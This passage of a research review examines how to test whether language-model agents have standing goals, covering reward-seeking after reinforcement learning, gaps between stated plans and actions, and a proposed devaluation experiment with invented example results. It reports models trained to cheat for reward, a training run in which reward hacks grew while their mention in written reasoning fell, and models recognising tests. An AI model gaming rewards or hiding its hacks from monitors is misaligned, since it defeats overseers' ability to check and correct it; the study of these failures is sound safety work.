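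Nobody told the model to please the grader, so this behavior is closer to a standing goal than any behavior in a test where the prompt names the target. However, the method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. The late checkpoint may also have been better at applying what it learned from the documents, though that alone wouldn't explain why the other preferences changed so little. Both comparisons are between earlier and later stages of reinforcement learning, and neither includes a version trained only to imitate written reasoning.

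To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. This version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

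The effect may not be general. In a project for a training course, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may be specific to o3's training.

More varied training might not prevent reward-seeking. Varying the coin's position during training helped in CoinRun because running to the right no longer always earned the reward. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the reward in every environment, so adding environments doesn't penalise it. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety may even favour reward-seeking, because a strategy that works in every environment gains an advantage over habits that work in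 only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like reward-seeking more common.

### Matched checkpoints in a game

None of these studies ran the same game perturbations on matched checkpoints of a large model. Højmark and colleagues tested matched checkpoints on programming and honesty tasks. *LLM CHESS* used a game but compared unrelated models.

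Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues came closest when they tried their key-and-lock game on four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: one from before any fine-tuning, two from intermediate stages, and the finished model. They described the game in ordinary English, told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time, and measured what it chose after a failure.

The finished model switched tools after one failure 95% of the time when it associated the first tool only weakly with the obstacle, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. Its pretrained expectations seemed to make it slower to switch, although part of the difference existed before any failure. Post-training made it switch more readily overall. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because if locks changed only 5% of the time, trying the key again would be better. The result reflects all of post-training,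 so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The team couldn't go further because no checkpoint played whole games well enough. Even the finished model won only 60% of games in which no lock had changed, and nearly all its losses came from replies that weren't valid actions. These checkpoints would fail a perturbation test's capability control even under the original rules. Stronger open models could make the experiment possible if their developers also publish the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 released *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, with its code and checkpoints, as part of a series for research on reinforcement learning, but it was trained on mathematics, so an experimenter would first have to check that it can play.

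## Do the agent's stated plans match what it does after a change?

A language-model agent can write down its plan before it acts. The Atari agents couldn't, so when one went the wrong way after a change, the experimenters could examine only its moves. A written plan could show whether an agent missed the change or noticed it and repeated the old route anyway, but only if the plan is related to the move that follows.

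### Four combinations of plan and move

Suppose a text game starts in a hall with one door to the west and one to the east. The prompt asks the agent to fetch the coin. In ten earlier episodes, which are still in the agent's context, the coin was in the library to the west. The experimenter then moves it to the kitchen to the east, and the description of the hall mentions a coin visible through the east door. The agent writes a plan and then chooses a door. These are invented results for 100 runs:

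| Plan | Move | Runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin from the kitchen | East | 55 | The agent noticed the change and acted on it |
| Fetch the coin from the kitchen | West | 25 | The agent noticed the change but repeated the old move |
| Fetch the coin from the library | West | 15 | The agent missed the change and acted on an outdated belief |
| Fetch the coin from the library | East | 5 | The agent copied an old plan, and something else determined the move |

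Judged by its moves alone, the agent succeeded in 60 runs and failed in 40. In 15 of the failures, the agent wrote that the coin was in the library, and an agent that believed this and wanted the coin should go west. In the other 25, or 31% of the 80 runs with an up-to-date plan, it wrote that the coin was in the kitchen but still went west. A clearer description of the hall might prevent the first 15 failures but probably not the other 25.

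Neither kind of failure shows that the agent has stopped pursuing the coin. The plan can also provide evidence about whether it has, because a plan usually states what the agent is after, where the agent believes it is, and what the agent will do next. For example, "fetch the key from the library" suggests a different goal, while "fetch the coin from the library" suggests an outdated belief about where the coin is. An experimenter who scores only whether the plan is right would miss this difference.

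The 55 runs in which everything agrees are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt names the coin and the description gives its location, so the agent can write a correct plan by combining two sentences from its input.

### Working out the best action and not taking it

The *knowing-doing gap* is a model's failure to act on what it has worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using Gemma 2, a family of small models now several generations old. The model had 50 presses on a set of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as it could. Each button gave a random reward around a fixed average that the model didn't know.

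The team told the model to use a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. It picks untried buttons first. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards so far are 1.41 for green, 0.45 for red and −1.91 for blue, and nobody has pressed yellow or orange. UCB picks yellow, whereas a greedy player would press green again.

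Schmied and colleagues counted the model as knowing what to do if its written calculation identified the same best button as the real algorithm. They then classified its action as optimal if it pressed the button with the highest score, greedy if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those already tried, and other if it did neither. The calculations of the 27-billion-parameter model were correct 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, it took the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share.)

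By these definitions, greedy and optimal actions differ only while some button remains untried, so the model was mainly failing to explore. When the harness made it try every button once at the start, it came close to UCB's results. Pressing the best button found so far is also a reasonable but short-sighted way to pursue a high total. So the mismatch is evidence that the model carried out its plan poorly, not that it had a different goal.

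The team also trained Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, with the buttons' payouts as the reward. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, then tried 12% more of the buttons. It also copied its context less. When an action appeared up to ten extra times there, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because they compared calculations with actions in the 27-billion-parameter model without this training, while their main training results are for the smaller models. Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the improvement, since models that learned to imitate UCB's choices did about as well as UCB itself.

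### Acting on a belief about an opponent

Later experiments found similar gaps in newer models, though the experiments differ in what they count as knowing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about an opponent. In its simplest game, both players repeatedly choose A or B, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier rounds. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model must estimate.

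The team asked each model for its estimate and also decoded one from its activations. They then calculated which action would give the highest reward if each estimate were right. In about 95% of games, that action would have produced a higher average reward than the model's own play. This figure is for the decoded estimates, but the stated ones showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 70B's performance was only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal play.

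Part of the explanation is that the models favoured the letter A, which has nothing to do with the opponent. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but much less when it was called B. Swapping the labels confirmed that the preference was for the letter and not the position in the list. In a perturbation test, a bias like this could make an agent seem attached to a target's old location just because it favours the name of the door leading there.

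The prompt required a single-letter answer, so these results may not apply to agents that reason at length before each move. In GPT-5.4 mini, a more capable model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

### Diagnosing a problem and responding badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) requires an agent to work out what has changed and then decide how to respond. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors, including demand, port congestion and the state of a canal, go through good and bad periods. The agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth, and has to include a written rationale with every order.

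A high final cost could mean that the agent misread the symptoms or that it responded badly. To separate these, Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that receives exactly the same observations as the agent. If the policy also had access to the hidden factors, it would do better partly because it had more information, and the comparison would confuse missing information with bad decisions. The policy calculates the probability of each hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the lowest-cost action from a short list. It still has one advantage over the language models, because it is given the true probabilities behind the simulation and they get only a description in words.

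The score compares the agent's cost with that of the reference policy and that of a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and tops up the stock to a fixed level:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562 ÷ 2,169 = 0.26. The table gives averages over the 50 simulated histories that each model faced:

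| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week the problems began. Two of the models still spent more than a rule that detected none.

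The last column is a poor measure of whether an agent failed to act. In the histories with long disruptions, it rises to between 34% and 43%, but weeks bad enough to notice are also bad enough to cause stockouts. Every model ran out of stock more often in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed. An agent can also avoid running out by spending far too much. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and weekly demand was about 20.

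Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake during a period of port congestion. Its stock had been at zero for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit, which were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. Its rationale explained this decision, so its action matched its stated plan, but the plan was bad because it didn't account for the diagnosis. An experimenter who scored only whether Claude named the problem would have mistaken this for a failure to carry out a good plan.

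### Plans that agents don't follow

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studies plans written as steps, which makes them easier to compare with what the agent does. Three models each wrote a plan for every task and then acted one step at a time with the plan in their context, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether all the steps it could match to actions happened in the planned order, and it allowed extra actions in between.

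On household tasks in a text game, the models kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of runs. The ranges were 28% to 45% and 42% to 68% on two sets of web tasks, and 12% to 25% on software tasks. (The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45% for three of the four sets, which leaves out the lowest result.)

Models followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed about 41% of plans with four or five steps and 12% of those with six or seven. A longer plan has more steps at which a model can depart from it, but that explains only part of the drop. If models were equally likely to follow each step in both groups, they should have followed about 28% of the longer plans. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, or they may include more steps that turn out to be unnecessary.

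This measure counts an agent as departing from its plan even when it skips a step that is no longer needed. For example, an agent might plan to search the drawer, then the shelf, then the desk for a book, and stop after finding it in the drawer. People also found it hard to judge whether an agent had kept to its plan. On 100 household runs, two human annotators had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each annotator was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34.

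After a perturbation, an agent may have to abandon its old plan to pursue its goal. If it planned to fetch the coin from the library, for example, it should drop that plan once it sees the coin in the kitchen. A test should therefore compare the agent's moves with the plan it writes after it has had a chance to see the change.

Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that carry out the plan in code. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the code divided the task into subgoals and handed them out in order. It reached 92% when the code tried several plans and kept the best attempt. But a match between plan and action in such a system is due more to the code than to the model.

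### Moving one piece on a chessboard

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) made a small layout change to 25 chess endgame puzzles, shifting a king or a pawn, and compared the moves and explanations of Mistral-7B, a small model, before and after. The model's move changed in 96% of the altered positions, but Parfenova concludes that its explanations were less clearly tied to the change.

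The same experiment also produced a figure of 81.6%, which doesn't conflict with that conclusion because it tracks a different move. The model chose a new move in 96% of the altered positions. The 81.6% is how often the change altered the guess of a decoder, a language model that tries to infer the chosen move from the explanation. So in at least 14% of the altered positions, the model chose a new move but the decoder's guess stayed the same.

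Even the 81.6% probably overstates how well the explanations tracked the change. In Parfenova's method, the decoder receives the board as well as the explanation, so a change in the board alone can change its guess. The decoder was also so rarely right that its accuracy couldn't fall after the change. And language models can give different answers to the same question, so the experiment needs a control in which the model answers again with the board unchanged.

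Parfenova's larger experiments suggest that the explanations contained little beyond the name of the move. GPT-4.1 mini explained its moves in 200 puzzles. On a subset of 50, Llama 3.3 70B identified the chosen move 68% of the time from the board and the full explanation. When Parfenova removed direct mentions of the move, this fell to 7.3%, compared with 4.7% from the board alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation such as "I move the king to e6 because it's more active there" matches the move to e6, but its reason would fit many other moves.

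The text still affected choices. Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the same 50 puzzles. The correct move was among its top three 42% of the time when it saw only the board, and 26% of the time when it also saw a brief explanation from an unrelated puzzle. Since irrelevant text can change the model's choice, a change in behaviour after someone edits an explanation doesn't show that the model was using the explanation's meaning.

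### Why written reasoning can mislead

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which concern *reward hacks*, or ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

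During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

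Developers can cause the same problem in other ways. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several, including pressure from a monitor that reads the reasoning, using one model to produce both the reasoning and the rewarded answer, and reasoning that never appears as text. If a model does some of its reasoning without writing it out, its written plan may omit part of what determines its moves.

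Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may not reveal why it acted. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about the steps a model took from questions about what influenced its answer. Perturbation tests are usually meant to answer the second kind of question. An agent might need to write out a route to the kitchen to get there, and the route could be accurate without mentioning whether the agent went there for the coin or because kitchens in such games usually contain something useful.

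*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, so the reasoning is unreliable if any one of them fails. An experimenter who relies on stated plans would need to check these conditions for the particular model and task.

### When agreement between plan and action counts

Agreement between an agent's plan and its actions is better evidence if the harness saves the plan before the agent acts. An explanation written afterwards can just describe what happened, which may be why some agents in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation reported a mixed goal.

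Asking for a plan beforehand gives the agent another reminder of the goal, so the experimenter should also run some episodes without the request. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, the request made little difference to DeepSeek-V4's success rate, which went from 44% to 48% on household tasks and from 38% to 36% on software tasks.

The plan also has to be specific enough that the agent's next move could contradict it. Suppose the hall has four doors and the agent writes "I'll look for the coin". Going through any door fits this plan, so a match is no evidence that the plan guided the move. If the agent instead writes "I'll take the east door", an agent guided by its plan might take that door 90% of the time, while one that chose at random would take it 25% of the time. Seeing the agent take the east door would then favor the first explanation by a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6.

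But a plan that has no effect on the agent's move can still match it for reasons other than chance. The agent might read the sentence about the coin by the east door and base both its plan and its move on it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to alter the plan and see whether the move changes too.

Changing "kitchen" to "library" would be a bad way to do this. An agent that wants the coin, and can see it in the kitchen, should ignore a plan that sends it to the library. It's better to alter something that the goal leaves open. If two equally short corridors lead to the kitchen and the agent has planned to take the northern one, the experimenter can change "north" to "south" in the saved plan and let the agent continue. These are invented results:

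| Plan in the agent's context | Takes the southern corridor |
|---|---|
| Original plan: north | 12% |
| Same plan in different words | 14% |
| Plan from an unrelated game | 45% |
| Edited plan: south | 86% |

The agent mostly follows the edited plan, and rewording alone has almost no effect. The unrelated plan makes the agent's choice nearly random, much as irrelevant explanations disrupted the ranking of chess moves, but it doesn't reliably send the agent south. The plan's meaning therefore seems to guide the move.

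The edited text should replace the agent's own plan, because it would work as a new instruction if it came in a user message. Even with that precaution, the test may exaggerate how much the agent normally relies on its plans. Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs affected actions more when written into the prompt than when the model held them only internally, but the stronger effect didn't consistently improve play.

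The experimenter can also edit the goal in the agent's plan, for instance by replacing "coin" with "key" while the original instruction still asks for the coin. If the agent then fetches the key, the plan can override the instruction, and the agent's apparent persistence in other runs may depend on what its plan contains. If the agent corrects the plan and fetches the coin, its pursuit of the coin doesn't depend on the plan alone, though it can still reread the instruction.

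## How could a test be built on which the explanations disagree?

Editing a saved plan can show whether the plan guides the agent's next move, but not where the goal in the plan came from. It might come from the prompt, earlier conversation, the conventions of similar games or the weights. To tell these sources apart, an experimenter needs an agent with a known history and a game in which each source would lead to a different move. The design below is a proposal, so its predictions come from reasoning, not data.

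### A hall with two doors

The agent reads a description like this one and chooses a door:

> You are in a hall. A torch burns beside the square door. The oval door leads to the ridged tunnel, and the square door leads to the smooth tunnel. A zarn lies at the end of the ridged tunnel. A plif lies at the end of the smooth tunnel. Choose a door.

The prompt states no goal, and the objects are invented, so the model can't have learned from its training text which is worth having. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also used unfamiliar names in a potion game, calling potions "daxes" and ingredients "blickets". Those words come from older psychology experiments, which the training text probably covers, so newly invented words are safer. The only familiar cue is the torch, which burns beside a random door, and a model that follows the conventions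 of adventure games might choose the lit door.

### Training a goal and then devaluing it

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a machine version of the devaluation tests that psychologists use on animals. They study compulsive behaviour, but the procedure also suits a test for goals. First, the agent learns from consequences, as rewards for its own actions change its weights. The experimenter then makes the rewarded outcome worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent. The agent gets no feedback during the final test.

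In the hall, this takes three steps:

1. The agent trains by reinforcement learning. A zarn earns a reward of 1 and a plif earns 0.5, but these numbers never appear in the text. The wording of the hall varies, while the zarn is always behind the oval door. "Fetch the zarn" and "take the oval door" therefore earn the same.
2. The agent trains without any doors. It finds a zarn and a plif on a table and picks one up. For some copies of the model the zarn now earns nothing, and for the others it still earns 1.
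3. The agent starts a new conversation in the hall and chooses one door.

Training of this kind is feasible even with a small model. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B for 512 episodes each on a text game with two buttons. Eight copies were rewarded for pressing B and then A, and they pressed that sequence in 4,039 of their 4,096 episodes. Each had a *yoked* twin, which received the same rewards whatever it pressed, and the twins pressed the sequence in 634 episodes. The starting model already favoured the sequence, so the rewards maintained this behaviour rather than teaching it from scratch. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training software, so that only the weights carried over to the next task.

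Yoked twins would also make a good control in the hall. They would read the same kind of text and receive the same number of rewards, but their rewards wouldn't depend on which object they fetched.

### What each explanation predicts

The test crosses three factors:

- **Value:** the zarn keeps its value or loses it.
- **Route:** each door leads to its usual tunnel, or the tunnels have swapped doors, which puts the zarn behind the square door.
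- **Information:** the prompt announces the change or doesn't. An unannounced loss of value happens only in training at the table. An unannounced swap appears in the description of the hall, without comment. For an announced loss of value, the experimenter uses copies that never experienced one and adds the sentence "Zarns are now worthless" to the prompt.

This makes eight combinations. If nothing has changed, the trained agent should take the oval door, which only confirms that the training worked. The table shows the five most informative combinations. "Either" means no preference, and an asterisk marks a prediction that another explanation shares in the same column.

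| Explanation | Not told: tunnels swap | Not told: zarn loses value | Not told: both | Told: zarn loses value | Told: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised routine | oval | oval | oval* | oval* | oval* |
| Genre convention | lit door | lit door | lit door | square* | oval* |
| Following the prompt | either* | either* | either* | square* | oval* |
| Goal inferred during the episode | either* | either* | either* | square* | oval* |
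| Standing goal | square | square | oval* | oval* | square |

The standing goal here is to get whichever object training has made the agent prefer. After the silent loss of value, that object is the plif. An announcement doesn't change the weights, so an agent that wants zarns for their own sake should still fetch one even when told in the prompt that it is worthless.

If the experimenter announces that zarns are worthless and the tunnels have also swapped, only an agent with a standing goal would take the square door. The easiest version to run includes only the announcement, but then an agent with a standing goal and an agent with a memorised routine would both take the oval door, and the experimenter could easily mistake the goal for a habit.

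If the agent's standing goal is to earn rewards, it should believe the announcement and avoid the zarn. All five explanations then predict the oval door in the last column, so the experimenter has to rely on the unannounced changes.

Changing both the route and the value also identifies an agent that uses a stored map, the strategy that Carvalho and colleagues describe. Such an agent would avoid the oval door once it no longer wanted zarns, but it wouldn't notice that the tunnels had swapped. In the first three columns it would choose oval, square and square, a pattern that none of the five explanations predicts.

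The experimenter should write down the expected choices before running the test. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) does this in a related test, where the scorer fixes the expected action in advance and the prompt never reveals it.

Each conversation should provide only one choice, because a model that has to give the same output repeatedly can get stuck in a loop. Everitt and colleagues point out this problem after considering the number of times a model measures a block as a sign of its commitment to the task. Counting how long an agent keeps fetching worthless zarns would have the same problem, since the count wouldn't distinguish deliberate persistence from habit.

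### Checking that the devaluation worked

If the agent still takes the oval door after the zarn has lost its value without any announcement, the training at the table may have failed. The experimenter can check by offering both objects on a new table, as psychologists offer rats both foods, and by asking the agent which object is behind each door. If the agent picks the plif from the table, knows which door leads to it and still goes to the zarn, its door choice is probably a routine. The agent may also have learned that the zarn has lost its value only on tables, so the devaluation phase should use shelves, baskets and other settings too.

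Schulz and Scheuber would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. If only the second copy keeps taking the oval door, repetition probably created the routine. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) varied the length of training for a simple artificial learner, giving it between 100 and 2,000 trials before lever presses stopped being rewarded. But longer training may not be enough to create a habit. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through overtraining.

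They also doubt that behaviour alone can show which explanation is right, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. Their most informative test would be to switch off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response and see whether the agent starts responding to the outcome's value again. Researchers can rarely isolate such a part in current language models.

### States that survive a fresh start

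Schulz and Scheuber call a change in a model's behaviour *in-context* if it disappears in a new conversation, and *lasting* if it persists because it is in the weights. Psychiatric manuals make a similar distinction based on whether symptoms persist after a drug has worn off.

An in-context goal comes from the prompt or from the current episode. The table can't separate these two sources, because the hall displays no points and the prompt states no goal. An extra condition can separate them by having the agent play ten rounds before the test choice, in the same conversation, with points on the screen for fetching plifs. An agent that infers its goal from points should then take the door to the plif, and lose this preference in a new conversation. An agent that only follows the prompt should still have no preference, since nothing in the prompt asks for points. An agent with a standing goal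 of fetching zarns should choose the zarn in both conversations.

If a behavior persists after a fresh start, that doesn't prove the agent has a standing goal, because routines and genre conventions are in the weights too. The test therefore also has to change the route.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) suggests another way to keep rewards out of the text. A model would explore a maze, and after each move the experimenter would push its internal activations in a positive or negative direction instead of reporting a reward. Another condition would reverse the rewards. The test wouldn't require training, but it would depend on having found the right direction.

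### Could the training text predict the result?

A model told that zarns are worthless might avoid them because people in its training text avoid worthless things. Schulz and Scheuber propose a *forecast* to check for this. At least two models from other developers read the same input and predict what a person would do and, separately, what a language model would do, under several wordings. The experimenter decides beforehand how close a prediction has to be to count as a match. If the forecasts match the result, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the experiment can't tell whether the model really changed or only continued familiar text.

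Schulz and Scheuber tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both effects. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four models, the forecasts missed two results. The original study had also found a fall in scores after a vacuum-cleaner manual, used as a neutral control, but the repeat did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted, and did so again in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat neither result as evidence of anxiety, but they see Claude's larger fall as a starting point for investigating that model's internal workings.

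In the hall, forecasters would probably predict that an agent told about worthless zarns will go for the plif, so going for it would be weak evidence of a goal. They should also read the hall's description without any announcement. If they still expect the agent to choose the square door, something in the wording favours it, and the experimenter needs to rewrite the description.

Forecasters can't read what training has put into the weights, so for the unannounced loss of value, Schulz and Scheuber would use a *told copy*, the model from before training with the training history described in its prompt. If the told copy chooses the same doors as the trained agent, the description has the same effect on those choices as the training. If it chooses different doors, training had an effect that the description didn't, provided that the told copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

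If the told copy behaved like the trained agent, that would be a bigger problem for Schulz and Scheuber's question, whether a machine shares a psychological process with people, than for this one. The trained agent in the hall has no description of its history, so if it avoids the zarn, the cause must be in its weights, whatever the told copy does. But rewards might have strengthened a character the model learned from its training text, such as a player who hunts for the best prize, and comparing the agent with the told copy can't rule that out.

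These checks are still rare. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text used a forecast or a told copy.

### How many episodes the test needs

Suppose the zarn has silently lost its value. If the agent's goal decides a third of its choices and it guesses on the rest, it will take the square door in 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 67% of episodes. Its yoked twin should take that door 50% of the time. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With the formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the number of episodes for each of the two agents is

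n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.67 − 0.50)² ≈ 128

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula, which yields 131, so about 130 episodes per agent is a sensible target. Detecting smaller effects takes many more episodes. If the difference were half as large, with the agent taking the square door only 58.5% of the time, each agent would need about 535.

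An experimenter who assumed that the baseline was exactly 50% could skip the yoked twin and would need only about 66 episodes. That would be risky, because models can be biased towards a word such as "oval" for reasons unrelated to the game. Testing all five combinations in the table makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk among the five tests raises the requirement to about 190 episodes per agent in each combination.

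These numbers hold only if episodes are independent, and repeated runs of the same hall or grid are not. One hall's wording may make the square door sound inviting. Running that hall 130 times would measure the agent's behaviour there precisely but reveal little about other halls. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this dependence as the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.30 and 0.77 on a benchmark for agents.

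With m runs of each hall, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. For ten runs per hall and an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. Thirteen halls with ten runs each would be equivalent to about 130 ÷ 5.5 = 24 independent episodes, and matching 131 independent episodes would take about 720 runs in 72 halls. Generating 131 different halls and running each one once would take far fewer runs.

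*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) mistakenly planned its sample as if every pair of runs were independent, then switched to treating the task as the unit. That left 36 tasks, and no calculation had shown that 36 would be enough. For one model, the measured effect was 27.6 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points.

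Testing one trained copy in 131 different halls shows only how that copy behaves. To learn whether this kind of training usually produces a goal, the experimenter has to train several copies and count each pair of twins as one observation, as Schulz did. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on its actions later learned a new task faster than its twin. If both twins in each pair were equally likely to learn faster, the chance of all eight pairs favoring the same side would be 2 ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.8%.

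### The model may recognise the test

Two doors and a zarn don't look much like ordinary work, so a capable model may well suspect a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of every behavioural measure, and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evidence on how much recognition matters is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one group found that it had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, while another found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions.

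Recognising a test distorts the result mainly when the model can guess which answer looks good. Honesty tests have an obvious right answer, but here neither door is the morally better choice. A prompt that doesn't mention the change also gives no hint of what the experimenter hopes to see. A suspicious model would more likely guess or repeat its routine, which would hide a standing goal but not make it look as if the model had one. Announced changes are more vulnerable, because a model told that "Zarns are now worthless" can easily infer that it is expected to react. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training beliefs into the weights instead of stating them in the prompt.

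The experimenter can also remove every run in which the model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. When *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) did this, the result of its main comparison barely changed. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

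### The game may be too hard

An agent that can't keep track of zarns and tunnels will look as though it has no goal. Invented names don't seem to be the main difficulty, though. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models infer from examples which weapon defeats which guardian in a text adventure. GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well with meaningful names and nonsense words, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonsense words on some tasks.

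The models had more trouble finding the hidden rule and acting on it. People beat the best model by 13 percentage points on a measure of efficient success and by 30 on explaining the rule. GPT-5.4-mini also did better when it only had to state the answer than when it had to carry out the steps. The hall avoids both difficulties, because the description gives the whole layout and the agent makes a single choice. An agent that can't say which door leads to the plif fails the capability control, so its choices shouldn't count as evidence for or against a goal.

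### The standing goal may have nothing to do with the game

A commercial model may have a standing goal of pleasing its users or its grader, but no goal concerning zarns. It would then show no preference in the hall, and the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that it has no standing goals. The training phase partly addresses this problem by giving some copies a preference that the experimenter knows about. If the test can't detect that preference, it is unlikely to detect an unknown one. If it can detect the trained preference, a model that shows no preference probably has no strong goal concerning those objects.

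To look for other goals, the experimenter could put different outcomes behind the doors. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) attaches outcomes that a model rates highly or poorly, such as a number of lives saved, to success at an unrelated task like writing an essay. Judges who can't see the outcomes then compare the essays. The paper reports a gap between what models rate highly and what they work for, so the experimenter can't rely on a model's ratings to choose the outcomes. They would have to try many, and would still miss any goal that nobody thought of.
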